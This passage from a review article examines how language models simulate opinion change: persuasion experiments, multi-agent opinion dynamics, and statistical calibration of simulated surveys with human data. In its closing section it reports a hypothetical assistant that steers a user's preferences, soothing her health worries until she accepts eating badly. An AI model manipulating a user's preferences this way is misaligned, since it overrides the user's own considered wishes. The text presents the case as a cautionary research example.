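| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

People and models both favoured long replies with links. They differed most clearly on novelty. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. Chen and colleagues also say that models respond more than people to formatting such as bullet points, but the evidence is thin because the values were almost the same (1.06 for people and 1.05 for models) and the value for people just missed statistical significance.

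They also classified the replies by type of appeal. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, but there were only about 60 such replies. Replies combining logic, emotion and credibility were far more common, and persuaded people 57% of the time and the models 66% of the time.

The task was hard because the post was the only information the models had about its writer. The labels are also imperfect, since a reply without a delta may still have started an exchange that later changed the writer's mind. Every writer in the data had been persuaded by at least one reply, so these writers were either unusually persuadable or had received unusually good arguments.

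### Why the studies disagree about the size of shifts

The three studies seem to disagree largely because their designs differ. Simulated people changed their opinions in small steps in one study, followed their peers too readily in another, and ranged from stubborn to gullible in the third.

| | Pohl and colleagues | Proma and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Three comments, leaning either way or neither | Ratings and reasons from several peers | One reply arguing against a post |
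| Answer | Five-point scale | Five-point scale | View changed or not |
| Starting opinion | The person's own | Invented by the model | The person's own post |
| Persona | Demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic | Demographics, personality | None |
| Simulated people compared with real ones | Changed more often, but less each time | Changed more, and more towards peers | Too resistant or too receptive, depending on the model |

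A model can express a slight concession on a five-point scale by moving one step, but on a yes-or-no question it must either keep its answer or reverse it. Models with similar reactions could therefore give opposite answers, which may be why the simulated writers on the forum ranged from stubborn to gullible.

The prompt can encourage change too. Proma and colleagues told the models to give a short reason "explaining your update", which implies that they should update. Pohl and colleagues suspect that models tend to act whenever a prompt mentions that they can, though they didn't test this. The studies also used different models. Proma and colleagues used only open models, some very small, and in both studies with a five-point scale, the larger models in a family often matched people more closely.

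Simulated persuasion experiments usually produce inflated average effects, and this can happen even when individual shifts are small. In the invented example above, suppose 12 of the 20 real people who changed moved towards the message and 8 moved away. The average effect is 3 × (12 − 8) / 100 = 0.12 points. If 50 of the 70 simulated people who changed moved towards it and 20 moved away, the average effect is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30 points. This is two and a half times as large, although each simulated shift was a third of the size of a real one. Pohl and colleagues used comments on both sides, so exaggerated effects in opposite directions could cancel in their overall averages.

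### Giving the simulated person explicit beliefs

In all these studies, the language model determines how far an argument moves the simulated person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the person's beliefs in a separate mathematical model. The language model reads the arguments and writes the replies, but a formula updates the beliefs.

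Moore and colleagues first recorded how real people responded. American participants discussed a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5, which argued against their initial position. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 after each GPT-5 message. In one group of 84 people, the researchers sorted the sequences of ratings into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back, and ended about 44 points closer. The two clusters are a convenient way to describe the data, but they don't prove that there are two types of people, because the sorting method always produces as many clusters as the researcher asks for.

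The simulated person's beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements in which the probability of one depends on the truth of others. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention span is more likely to think social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues built networks for 27 claims, with three or four supporting beliefs on average. They used language models, not human data, to link the beliefs. One model proposed the beliefs and the links between them, and another estimated how likely each combination of true and false statements was. These estimates supplied the networks' probabilities.

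In each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate points. For each one, it estimates how strongly the point supports the persuader's goal (s, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief (r, from 0 to 1), and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. Every simulated person responds to just one of these three kinds of appeal, and this determines the point's force, φ. The formula then computes

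f = (φ / 3) × r and u = 2 × (s − 0.5)

and multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + f × u if u is positive, or divides them by 1 + f × |u| if it is negative. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

For example, if a supporting belief has a probability of 40% and a point has f = 0.5 and s = 0.9, then u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. The odds of the supporting belief rise from 0.67 to 0.93, a probability of 48%. If the main claim has a probability of 70% when the supporting belief is true and 30% when it is false, the person's belief in the main claim rises from 46% to 49%. A single point therefore changes belief in the main claim only a little, and only through the supporting beliefs it is relevant to.

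### How the explicit model compares with people

Moore and colleagues compared this target with two prompted ones, a plain language model playing a person and a model whose prompt also described the belief network but gave no formula for updating it. The formula seemed to help much more in some comparisons with real people than in others.

| | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Error in replaying real conversations |
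|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.143 |
| Plain prompting | 64.7 | 0.145 |
| Prompting with the network described | 64.2 | 0.145 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores based on the conversations and belief ratings. The network scored as high as real people and much higher than prompting. But the scores come from only one language model, and a conversation can be convincing without matching what any particular person would do.

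In the replay test, Moore and colleagues started each simulated person with a real participant's beliefs, then compared the result with that of another real participant who had started from a similar position. In the last row, a second real person replaces the simulation. All four errors are nearly the same, and they come from conversations about a single claim, so Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot. They also didn't include a target that never changes its beliefs, which could have predicted the outcomes well because about half the participants in this group hardly changed theirs.

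Another test used a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. On a 100-point scale, the plain target moved 8 points more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, and the target with the network in its prompt moved 10 points more. The Bayesian target moved 7 points less. In one extreme case, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain target by less than a point, while repetition moved it by 89.

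The Bayesian target resists the repetitive persuader largely because its formula gives little weight to a sentence with no logical, emotional or authoritative appeal. Real participants never faced this persuader, so the study doesn't show how far it would have moved them. A third of the simulated personality types respond only to authority, yet real participants tended to move less when GPT-5 relied on it. The formula also has nothing that makes beliefs drift back after an early shift, as they did among the participants who moved most.

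Still, the choice of target can change which persuader looks best. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading language models and the repetitive persuader, which repeats one sentence four times, by how far they moved each target. The repetitive persuader came last with the Bayesian target, second with the plain target and first with the target that had the network in its prompt. Using a prompted target to train a persuasive system, or to test how dangerous one is, could therefore reward repetition.

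## Opinion change over many rounds of interaction

On a social network, people who change their minds also change what they post, and their posts influence others. To study this, researchers simulate groups of agents, each a language model playing one person. Every agent gets a persona and a starting opinion. In each round, it writes a short post, reads posts by some of the others and updates its opinion. The new opinion goes into its prompt for the next round, usually along with earlier posts.

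The researcher decides whose posts each agent reads and how to turn text into numbers. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah is fictional, so the models had no knowledge of him. A separate program scored how positive each post was. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten agents instead discussed subsidies for electric cars and rated the same six statements after every round.

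### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Most of these studies compare their results with equations that are much older than language models. In the DeGroot model, from 1974, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions, including their own. A connected group that follows this rule normally ends in consensus. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, adds a pull back to each person's starting opinion:

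xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ × Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j. The weights add up to 1. The number sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence.

Suppose two people start at 0 and 100, give each other's opinion the same weight as their own, and have a susceptibility of 0.8. The average of their opinions is 50, so the first moves to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 and the second to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. The average is still 50, so they stay at 40 and 60. With a susceptibility of 1, which gives the DeGroot model, both would move to 50. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can therefore produce lasting disagreement, but no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions.

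If simulated opinions fit this equation, they follow a simple rule, but the fit doesn't show that people follow the same rule or are equally susceptible to influence.

### How small errors grow

Suppose an agent's neighbours never change their opinions, and each round the agent closes a fixed share *a* of the remaining gap between its opinion and theirs. After *n* rounds, (1 − *a*)ⁿ of the original gap remains. The table compares a person who closes 5% of the remaining gap each round with a simulated person who closes 10%.

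| Rounds | Gap left at 5% per round | Gap left at 10% per round | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 18 |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 24 |
| 50 | 8% | 1% | 7 |

An error of five points, which a single-round test could easily miss, grows to about 25 points by the tenth round. It later shrinks because the real and simulated opinions both end up agreeing with their neighbours'. An error in the direction of movement does not shrink like this. If real opinions stay put but simulated ones move 2% of the way towards some other view each round, they cover a third of the distance after 20 rounds and eventually all of it. In a full simulation the neighbours are simulated too, so their errors also enter everyone else's prompts.

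Pohl and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call "simulation drift." Most of the models they tested were unbiased on average only when starting from people's real opinions. From the second round of a longer simulation, agents start from opinions the model produced, and they may soon hold combinations of opinions and personas for which nobody has checked how the model updates opinions. Pohl and colleagues inferred this danger from one round and did not measure it over several. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), which presents a general-purpose social simulator, also warns that early errors can accumulate and grow.

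### Simulations compared with equations

He and colleagues concluded that their agents' opinions largely followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model for all the language models they tested except Mistral Large, or four of the five. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so the agents gave little weight to their starting opinions.

The prompts may explain much of this fit. They had agents combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, and in the Friedkin-Johnsen condition they also included each agent's first opinion. The equation uses these same inputs. It was also flexible, with 25 adjustable parameters for five agents and only 95 opinions to fit over 20 rounds.

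Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran six language models under identical conditions and compared how well several equations of opinion change fitted the results. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted best for three of the six. For some language models, the best equation changed when the topic became a four-day working week or when the group was larger.

Their most useful addition is a control condition in which agents answered the questions 20 times without discussion. The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' opinions, which range from −1 to 1, for the four models with results in both conditions. The standard deviation was 0.47 at the start.

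| Model | After 20 rounds with discussion | After 20 rounds without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much when they never heard from one another as when they did. Without that control, a researcher would have attributed the consensus to discussion, although repeated questioning alone produced it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns of this kind of error, in which researchers mistake an agent's inconsistency across rounds for a social phenomenon.

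More firmly worded personas removed part of the problem, since every agent given one stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds when there was no discussion. With discussion, 40% of Claude Opus 5's agents ended up on the other side, while GPT-4.1's two camps remained far apart. When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1's agents chose like-minded peers, while GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no such preference. The choice of language model can therefore determine whether a simulated society ends in consensus or division, and the study has no human data to show which outcome is more realistic.

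In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents party leanings and activity levels taken from Twitter users who discussed the 2022 Italian election, then simulated 21 days of posting, replying and following. They also applied the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the same changing network. Both methods moved many opinions towards neutral, but the language models did so in sudden steps. On civil rights, for example, supporters of one centrist alliance jumped to full approval while the other groups stayed still. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted gradual shifts in several groups.

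Composta and colleagues see the abrupt shifts as a limitation of the language models, but they compared those shifts only with the equation. They used the real Twitter data to check replies and toxic language, not changes in opinion. Abrupt shifts could be more realistic than a smooth curve, since the real people Pohl and colleagues studied made few but large shifts.

### Pulls towards the model's own view

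Early simulations suggested that something besides the other agents was moving opinions. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* that agents drifted towards a consensus that matched the scientific evidence. This makes them poor models of people who reject that consensus, for instance on climate change. Opinions split into camps only after the researchers prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

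Moving towards the truth can be realistic. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, compared groups of agents playing Democrats or Republicans with human groups, and both came to hold more accurate beliefs through deliberation. But the similar end points don't show that the agents learned from one another, because they could also have reverted to information already in the model.

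Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tried to separate these influences. They simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using three families of open models. They then fitted equations with and without a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents. Adding this pull reduced the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The Friedkin-Johnsen model without it did hardly better than the DeGroot model, because agents were barely attached to their starting opinions. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted equation was approximately

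next opinion = 0.669 × current opinion + 0.004 × neighbours' average + 0.038 × starting opinion + 0.289 × 0.85

on a scale where −1 is full opposition and 1 is full support. The last term is the shared pull, towards 0.85. If these weights stay the same, an agent that starts at −1 will settle at about 0.64, and one that starts at 1 will settle at about 0.87. Both end up as supporters, and their neighbours have almost nothing to do with it.

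Other models responded more to their neighbours, especially Gemma 3 on gun control. In all nine combinations of model and topic, however, the shared pull was towards support. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned position. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may partly reflect the prompts or the program that scored the posts, not just the model's own leanings.

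Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for changes in opinion that the Friedkin-Johnsen model rules out. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, gave probabilities for the most likely diseases, and revised them over five rounds after seeing another agent's answer. Under this model, no agent's probability for a disease can rise above the highest probability that any of the agents gave it at the start. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease exceeded that limit by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs. In one run it rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

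Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling each agent whatever its neighbours say. They add it to the averaging rule:

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + α × [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ × [bᵢ − xᵢ(k)]

Here xᵢ(k) is agent i's set of probabilities in round k, j is the agent whose answer i sees, and bᵢ is the anchor. α and βᵢ set how strongly agent i is pulled toward j's answer and toward the anchor. If bᵢ is the agent's starting opinion, the result is a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If bᵢ lies elsewhere, opinions can move outside their starting range.

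Pokharel and Dantu also tested their formula on runs they had not used for fitting, because a formula with extra adjustable numbers will nearly always fit old data better. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in the agents' movements, compared with about 5% for the older equations. It did no better than the older equations for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes mainly from one model on a task with right answers. The anchors also need not be correct. Llama's groups moved most but settled on the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

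### Comparisons with real people

Two studies follow real people's opinions more closely. *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues) is a framework presented at the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, and *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from human discussions.

| Human data used to check the results | Studies |
|---|---|
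| None | He and colleagues; Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues; Probine and colleagues; Pokharel and Dantu |
| Replies and toxic language, but not opinions over time | Composta and colleagues |
| Whether groups become more accurate | Chuang and colleagues, *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* |
| Changes of stance by social media users | Gu and colleagues |
| Opinions before, during and after the same discussions | Chuang and colleagues, *DEBATE* |

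Gu and colleagues simulated about 1,000 active users in each of three online debates. At each of 2,000 steps, one user saw a few posts and wrote a new one, and sometimes unfollowed one account and followed another. The language model worked from the user's real past posts rather than a numerical opinion. Most users never changed their stance, so Gu and colleagues scored accuracy only among those who did. The averages below are calculated from their results for five language models.

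| | COVID vaccines | War in Ukraine | 2024 US election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Equation | 33.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% |
| Average of the language models | 37.2% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| Best language model | 40.5% | 45.7% | 44.8% |

The equation here was a 2021 model in which users also change whom they follow, not the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The best language model in each debate beat the equation, but a different language model was best each time, and a researcher could not have known in advance which to choose. On average, the language models clearly beat the equation only on vaccines, and five of their 15 individual results were below the equation's.

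Scoring only the users who switched stance also ignores false predictions of change. With three possible stances, a predictor that moved every user at random to one of the other two would be right for half of the switchers on average, which is better than any of the models did, but wrong for everyone who kept their stance. Accuracy across all users was typically 80% to 90%, though the no-change baseline would also score well on that measure.

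In another experiment without human data, Gu and colleagues showed the simulated users bad news about vaccines, and average support for vaccines rose. They suggest that the pro-vaccine majority responded by defending its position. Support could also have risen because the simulated users moved towards the model's own view. In an earlier trial, Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts when told to oppose vaccines.

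*DEBATE* provides the closest match between real and simulated discussions. Its 2,788 American participants formed 697 groups of four, each discussing one of 107 topics. Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale, held three rounds of posts and one-to-one chats with a different group member each round, and then gave a final private rating. The researchers therefore know everything each participant read. Each simulated participant received their real counterpart's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and first post.

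Simulated groups converged too much. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 points among people and 0.34 among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents also moved too readily towards the opinions of their conversation partners, much as the models tested by Proma and colleagues appeared to. For example, one participant began by certainly disagreeing that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and was still calling them biased in the last round. The agent simulating this participant said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

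The spread of opinions in public posts fell by 0.08 among people, 0.18 among the Llama agents and 0.37 under a DeGroot model fitted to the data. Agents that followed the DeGroot model more closely would have been less like people on this measure, which is why an equation is a poor substitute for human data.

*DEBATE* also provides direct evidence that errors compound. Errors were consistently larger when agents saw earlier messages that they and the other agents had generated than when they saw the real messages, even though the discussions lasted only three rounds and less than half an hour. None of these studies has matched human opinions for the 20 or more rounds that many simulations run.

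## Correcting simulated change with human data

To measure and remove errors in simulated opinion change, researchers need real answers from some of the people they simulate.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts two ways of using a simulation. In heuristic validation, researchers check the simulation against human data in one setting, then rely on its results in a related setting where they have none. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers in the setting they are studying and use them to correct the simulation's estimate. The corrected estimate stays valid even if the model is wrong.

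Heuristic validation can mislead even when the model scores well. In one test the paper cites, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using those labels gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. As with simulated trends and treatment effects, the bias comes from errors that differ between the dates or groups being compared.

### The correction formula

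The usual method of calibration is prediction-powered inference, also known as rectification. Let ŷ be a simulated answer and y the real answer from the same person. Then

corrected estimate = average of ŷ over all N simulated people + average of (y − ŷ) over the n people with both answers

To apply this to change, let y and ŷ be a person's real and simulated change between two waves. Suppose a simulation of 10,000 people shows support rising by 8 points. A random 500 of those people answered the real survey in both waves. For these 500, the simulation shows a rise of 7 points, but the true rise was 2. The corrected estimate for the whole population is 8 + (2 − 7) = 3 points.

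This works because the 500 are a random sample, so the model's average error among them should be close to its average error among all 10,000. If the model exaggerated everyone's change by another 20 points, both simulated averages would rise by 20 and the answer would still be 3.

The same sum can be written as 2 + (8 − 7), where 2 is the human estimate and (8 − 7) is the simulation's correction. The correction suggests that the 500 people happened to include slightly too few whose support was rising. A no-change baseline would leave the estimate at 2, because it predicts zero change for everyone. A simulation can improve the estimate only if it contains some information about who changes.

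The correction can't fix an unrepresentative human sample. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, stress that the people surveyed and the people simulated must represent the same population, and that the method doesn't remove the bias caused by people refusing to take part. If panel members who change their minds are more likely to drop out before the second wave, the corrected estimate will understate change too.

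### When the simulation saves money

The simulation's errors also vary from person to person, which can make the corrected estimate noisier than the human one. Researchers therefore multiply every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, they ignore the simulation, and with λ = 1, they use the formula above. If the n people with real answers are separate from the N simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is

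λ² × Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − λŷ) / n

At the best λ, this variance is lower than the variance from the human data alone by a fraction ρ² / (1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real change. With unlimited simulated people, the reduction is ρ², which is equivalent to having 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human respondents.

| Correlation between simulated and real change | Reduction in variance | Equivalent increase in respondents |
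|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 96% |

The wrong weight can make the corrected estimate less precise. If simulated change varies as much between people as real change does and the correlation is 0.3, giving simulated change full weight increases the estimate's variance by 40%. The best weight is then about 0.3, and the corrected estimate in the example is 2.3 points instead of 3.

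Noise in people's answers limits how much even an excellent simulation could help. On the abortion question that Kiley and Vaisey analysed, about six out of seven switches were temporary. Suppose lasting change accounts for a seventh of the variance in observed change. A simulation that predicted lasting change perfectly, but none of the noise, would then have a squared correlation of 1/7 with observed change, and using it would improve precision only as much as adding 17% more respondents.

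Old survey answers can also replace the simulation when the goal is to estimate the level of opinion in a new wave, so they are a baseline that a language model should have to beat. If people's answers in the two waves have a correlation of 0.7, using the first wave's answers as predictions makes the estimate as precise as one from almost twice as many respondents without them.

### Results with 100 human answers

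*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on two American panel surveys. In one, about 8,500 people reported what they had eaten over 24 hours, and the target was average energy intake. The other was the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, from which the study used one question comparing people's standard of living with their parents' and another on how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions.

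They used four small models and four simulation methods, then corrected the results with 100 human answers. Bias is the size of the error as a percentage of the true average, and the table shows its average over the three questions. The last column gives the range across questions.

| Method | Bias, simulation alone | Bias after correction | Equivalent increase in respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.0–2.8% |
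| Fine-tuning on a separate set of opinion questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3–1.9% |
| Prompting with demographic facts | 55.6% | 4.3% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Prompting with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1.0–14.2% |

Krsteski and colleagues report a bias of 24% to 86% for simulation alone, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. For the opinion questions, that baseline picked answers at random. For diet, it repeated what people had reported for the previous day, and its estimate of average energy intake was off by 7.6%, while both prompting methods were off by more than 80%.

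The correction reduced bias mainly by relying on the 100 people. The best weights for the simulations averaged about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the human answers. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulations full weight, the estimates became less precise, as if 32% to 43% of the respondents had been lost.

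Human answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, but the same answers can't be used for the correction, because a model usually fits the people it was trained on better than others and its errors would look too small. When 1,000 human answers about diet were divided between the two uses, bias was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Bias averaged 1.2% when fine-tuning got 200 answers or fewer and 3.0% when it got 600 or more. The extra fine-tuning improved precision by only about one percentage point. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of the human answers for correction, except when the goal is a model that can answer follow-up questions. The 20/80 split comes from one question and may not suit others.

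A single correction for the whole population can make some groups' estimates worse. On diet, it reduced the bias for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. It also shifts every group's estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the simulated gaps between generations. A study of generational replacement would need enough human answers to correct each generation separately.

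These are all estimates of levels. The study shows that the correction works on panel data, but it doesn't show how well simulations predict changes of opinion, because each of the two opinion questions appeared in only one wave.

### Language models against ordinary prediction

Wei and Zhu tested many more questions, covering 37 opinion outcomes from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health outcomes from a 2017 survey. They made predictions for more than three million people in a census survey that records demographics but not opinions. Predictions from ordinary statistical models trained on earlier waves helped as much as surveying 7.5% more people for the opinion outcomes and 12.2% more for the health outcomes. Predictions from the best language models helped as much as surveying 2.8% and 2.6% more. Gains were usually even smaller for estimates of how an outcome varied with age, sex,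 race or education.

Models trained on survey answers have an advantage in tracking change, because a survey that repeats a question has old answers to train on. If those answers are out of date, they only reduce the gain in precision, because the correction still removes the resulting bias. Language models are more useful for new questions, such as one about an event that happened last week, because a pollster has no earlier answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as an ordinary model trained on roughly 1,000 answers.

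### Can digital twins replace missing respondents?

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called statistical substitutability. Digital twins pass if a smaller human sample plus the twins' predictions gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the full human study. If a study keeps only a share s of its planned respondents, the correlation between the twins' predictions and people's responses must exceed √(1 − s), even with unlimited twins. Replacing a tenth of the respondents requires a correlation of about 0.32, and replacing half requires about 0.71.

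In an experiment, this correlation has to hold within the treatment and control groups. The twins must predict which people answer unusually high or low for their group, because the human data already show the difference between the groups.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to 12 experiments using the published Twin-2K-500 twins. The median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. They then removed 10% of the human answers at random, 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never made up for the missing answers.

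How well the digital twins reproduced an average effect was almost unrelated to how well they predicted individuals. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 SD among people and 0.94 SD among twins, but the correlation between individuals and their twins was 0.003. The experiment with the highest correlation had an effect of 0.22 SD among people and −0.04 SD among twins.

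Many of these experiments have little to do with anything in a persona, so Wang and colleagues added a case that should have been easier because a person's party matters directly. In a survey of 1,056 American partisans, Democrats and Republicans overestimated how negatively the other party saw them. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of only 0.22. When Wang and colleagues used the models to make estimates for a second group of partisans, the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, with a weight calculated from the whole human sample. With weights calculated from smaller samples, the simulations often made the estimates less precise. More detailed personas helped some models and hurt others.

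Correcting averages was much easier. With 500 human answers, GPT-4.1-mini's average error, measured against the original survey, fell from 46.6 points to 3.5. But 500 people can also give a reasonable estimate without a model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* asks whether researchers with enough human data to measure a model's error would be just as happy using that data alone. Many would be if adding the model brought a gain of only a few percent.

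None of these tests measured the correlation between simulated and real change from one wave to the next. It could be lower than the correlation for opinion levels, since stable traits such as party and education help predict what people think but may do little to predict when they will change their minds.

### Correcting simulated experiments

In an experiment, the simulated treatment and control groups each need their own correction. Suppose a message raises support by 8 points in the simulation, but real people score on average 1 point lower than their simulated counterparts in the treatment group and 4 points higher in the control group. The corrected effect is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3 points.

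van Loon and Kanopka work out this approach for experiments in which the model makes predictions for everyone but researchers measure only some people's real answers. Under stated conditions on the design, their estimates of the average effect are unbiased even in small samples. The inflated effects typical of simulated persuasion therefore don't bias the result.

Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven ways to estimate the effect, including the plain difference between the human groups. Three of the others use one prediction per person, and three use two, one with the message and one without. The package also helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

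Here too, simulation has so far only modestly reduced the need for human data. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) introduced the idea of treating predictions as extra information alongside a human sample. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave estimates that were at best as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions.

### Why a correction does not carry forward

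Forecasting is harder because nobody has human answers from the future. A researcher might measure the model's error today and subtract it from next year's simulation. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are now the simulated averages at the two dates and e is the error at the first, the estimated change is

(ŷ₂ − e) − (ŷ₁ − e) = ŷ₂ − ŷ₁

The error cancels out, so the simulated change is the same as before the correction. The series now starts at the right level, which may make it look more trustworthy, but its trend is no more accurate.

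In the Korean survey of media use, correcting Gemini's 2025 estimate with its 2024 error made the estimate much less accurate. Gemini's 2024 estimate of the share of people who had used generative AI was 26.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting that error from its 2025 estimate of 36.9% gives 10.7%, but the real figure was 31.6%. The correction increased the error from 5.3 points to 20.9, which is worse than assuming that nothing had changed since 2024.

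Researchers could instead measure the error in simulated change between two past survey waves and subtract it from the next simulated change. This does alter the trend, but it assumes that the model's error on the next year's events will equal its error on the last year's.

A correction based on early human data can miss later changes, even within a single experiment. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) used a language model to simulate customers in a test of same-day delivery. Correcting the simulation with the first week of human data brought the simulated effect much closer to the result of the full experiment but left a gap. The share of customers choosing same-day delivery varied during the experiment by up to 40% of its initial value, and the simulation could not represent these changes.

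Corrections can also fail to carry over from old experiments to new ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tests two correction methods on experiments from the website Upworthy. The simpler method fitted a straight line between simulated and human results, but its corrected effects still differed from the human ones in experiments that weren't used to fit the line.

A simulated tracking survey therefore needs some real respondents in every wave. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of human answers among questions before collecting any. The variance formula suggests collecting more answers to questions on which people's opinions change in different ways and the model predicts those differences poorly.

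### Valid for a particular use

The framing experiment shows why it makes little sense to call a model valid in general. The twins came close to the average effect, so they could have helped a researcher guess the study's overall result, but they could not have stood in for individual participants.

In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) argue that researchers should judge a simulated sample by what they intend to do with it. They distinguish between predicting individuals' answers, matching the spread of answers in a population, and preserving relationships such as differences between age groups. In a European survey on attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of four models at predicting individuals' answers, but others sometimes came closer to the real spread. Several models put age and education groups in roughly the right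 order on broad attitudes, even where the models' averages were wrong. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues do not combine these results into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the score would hide such trade-offs.

If every use needs its own human data, simulation loses much of its appeal for anyone who hoped to stop surveying people. But the amount of data needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. A team using simulated answers to find confusing questions can check the results in a small pilot. A government that wants to know whether support for a policy has risen needs real answers from both dates.

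## Simulated people in alignment research on changing preferences

Alignment researchers use simulated people partly to avoid exposing real people to manipulation. Unlike pollsters, they often can't collect a few hundred human answers to correct the simulation, so their results depend more on whether simulated preferences change as real ones do.

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, which scores everything the AI might do, and train the AI to earn a high total. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. It isn't clear which instruction the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could also soothe her worries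 about her health until she no longer minds eating badly. Alice would end up satisfied, but she might have been horrified by that outcome when she gave the first instruction.

### Dynamic-reward Markov decision processes

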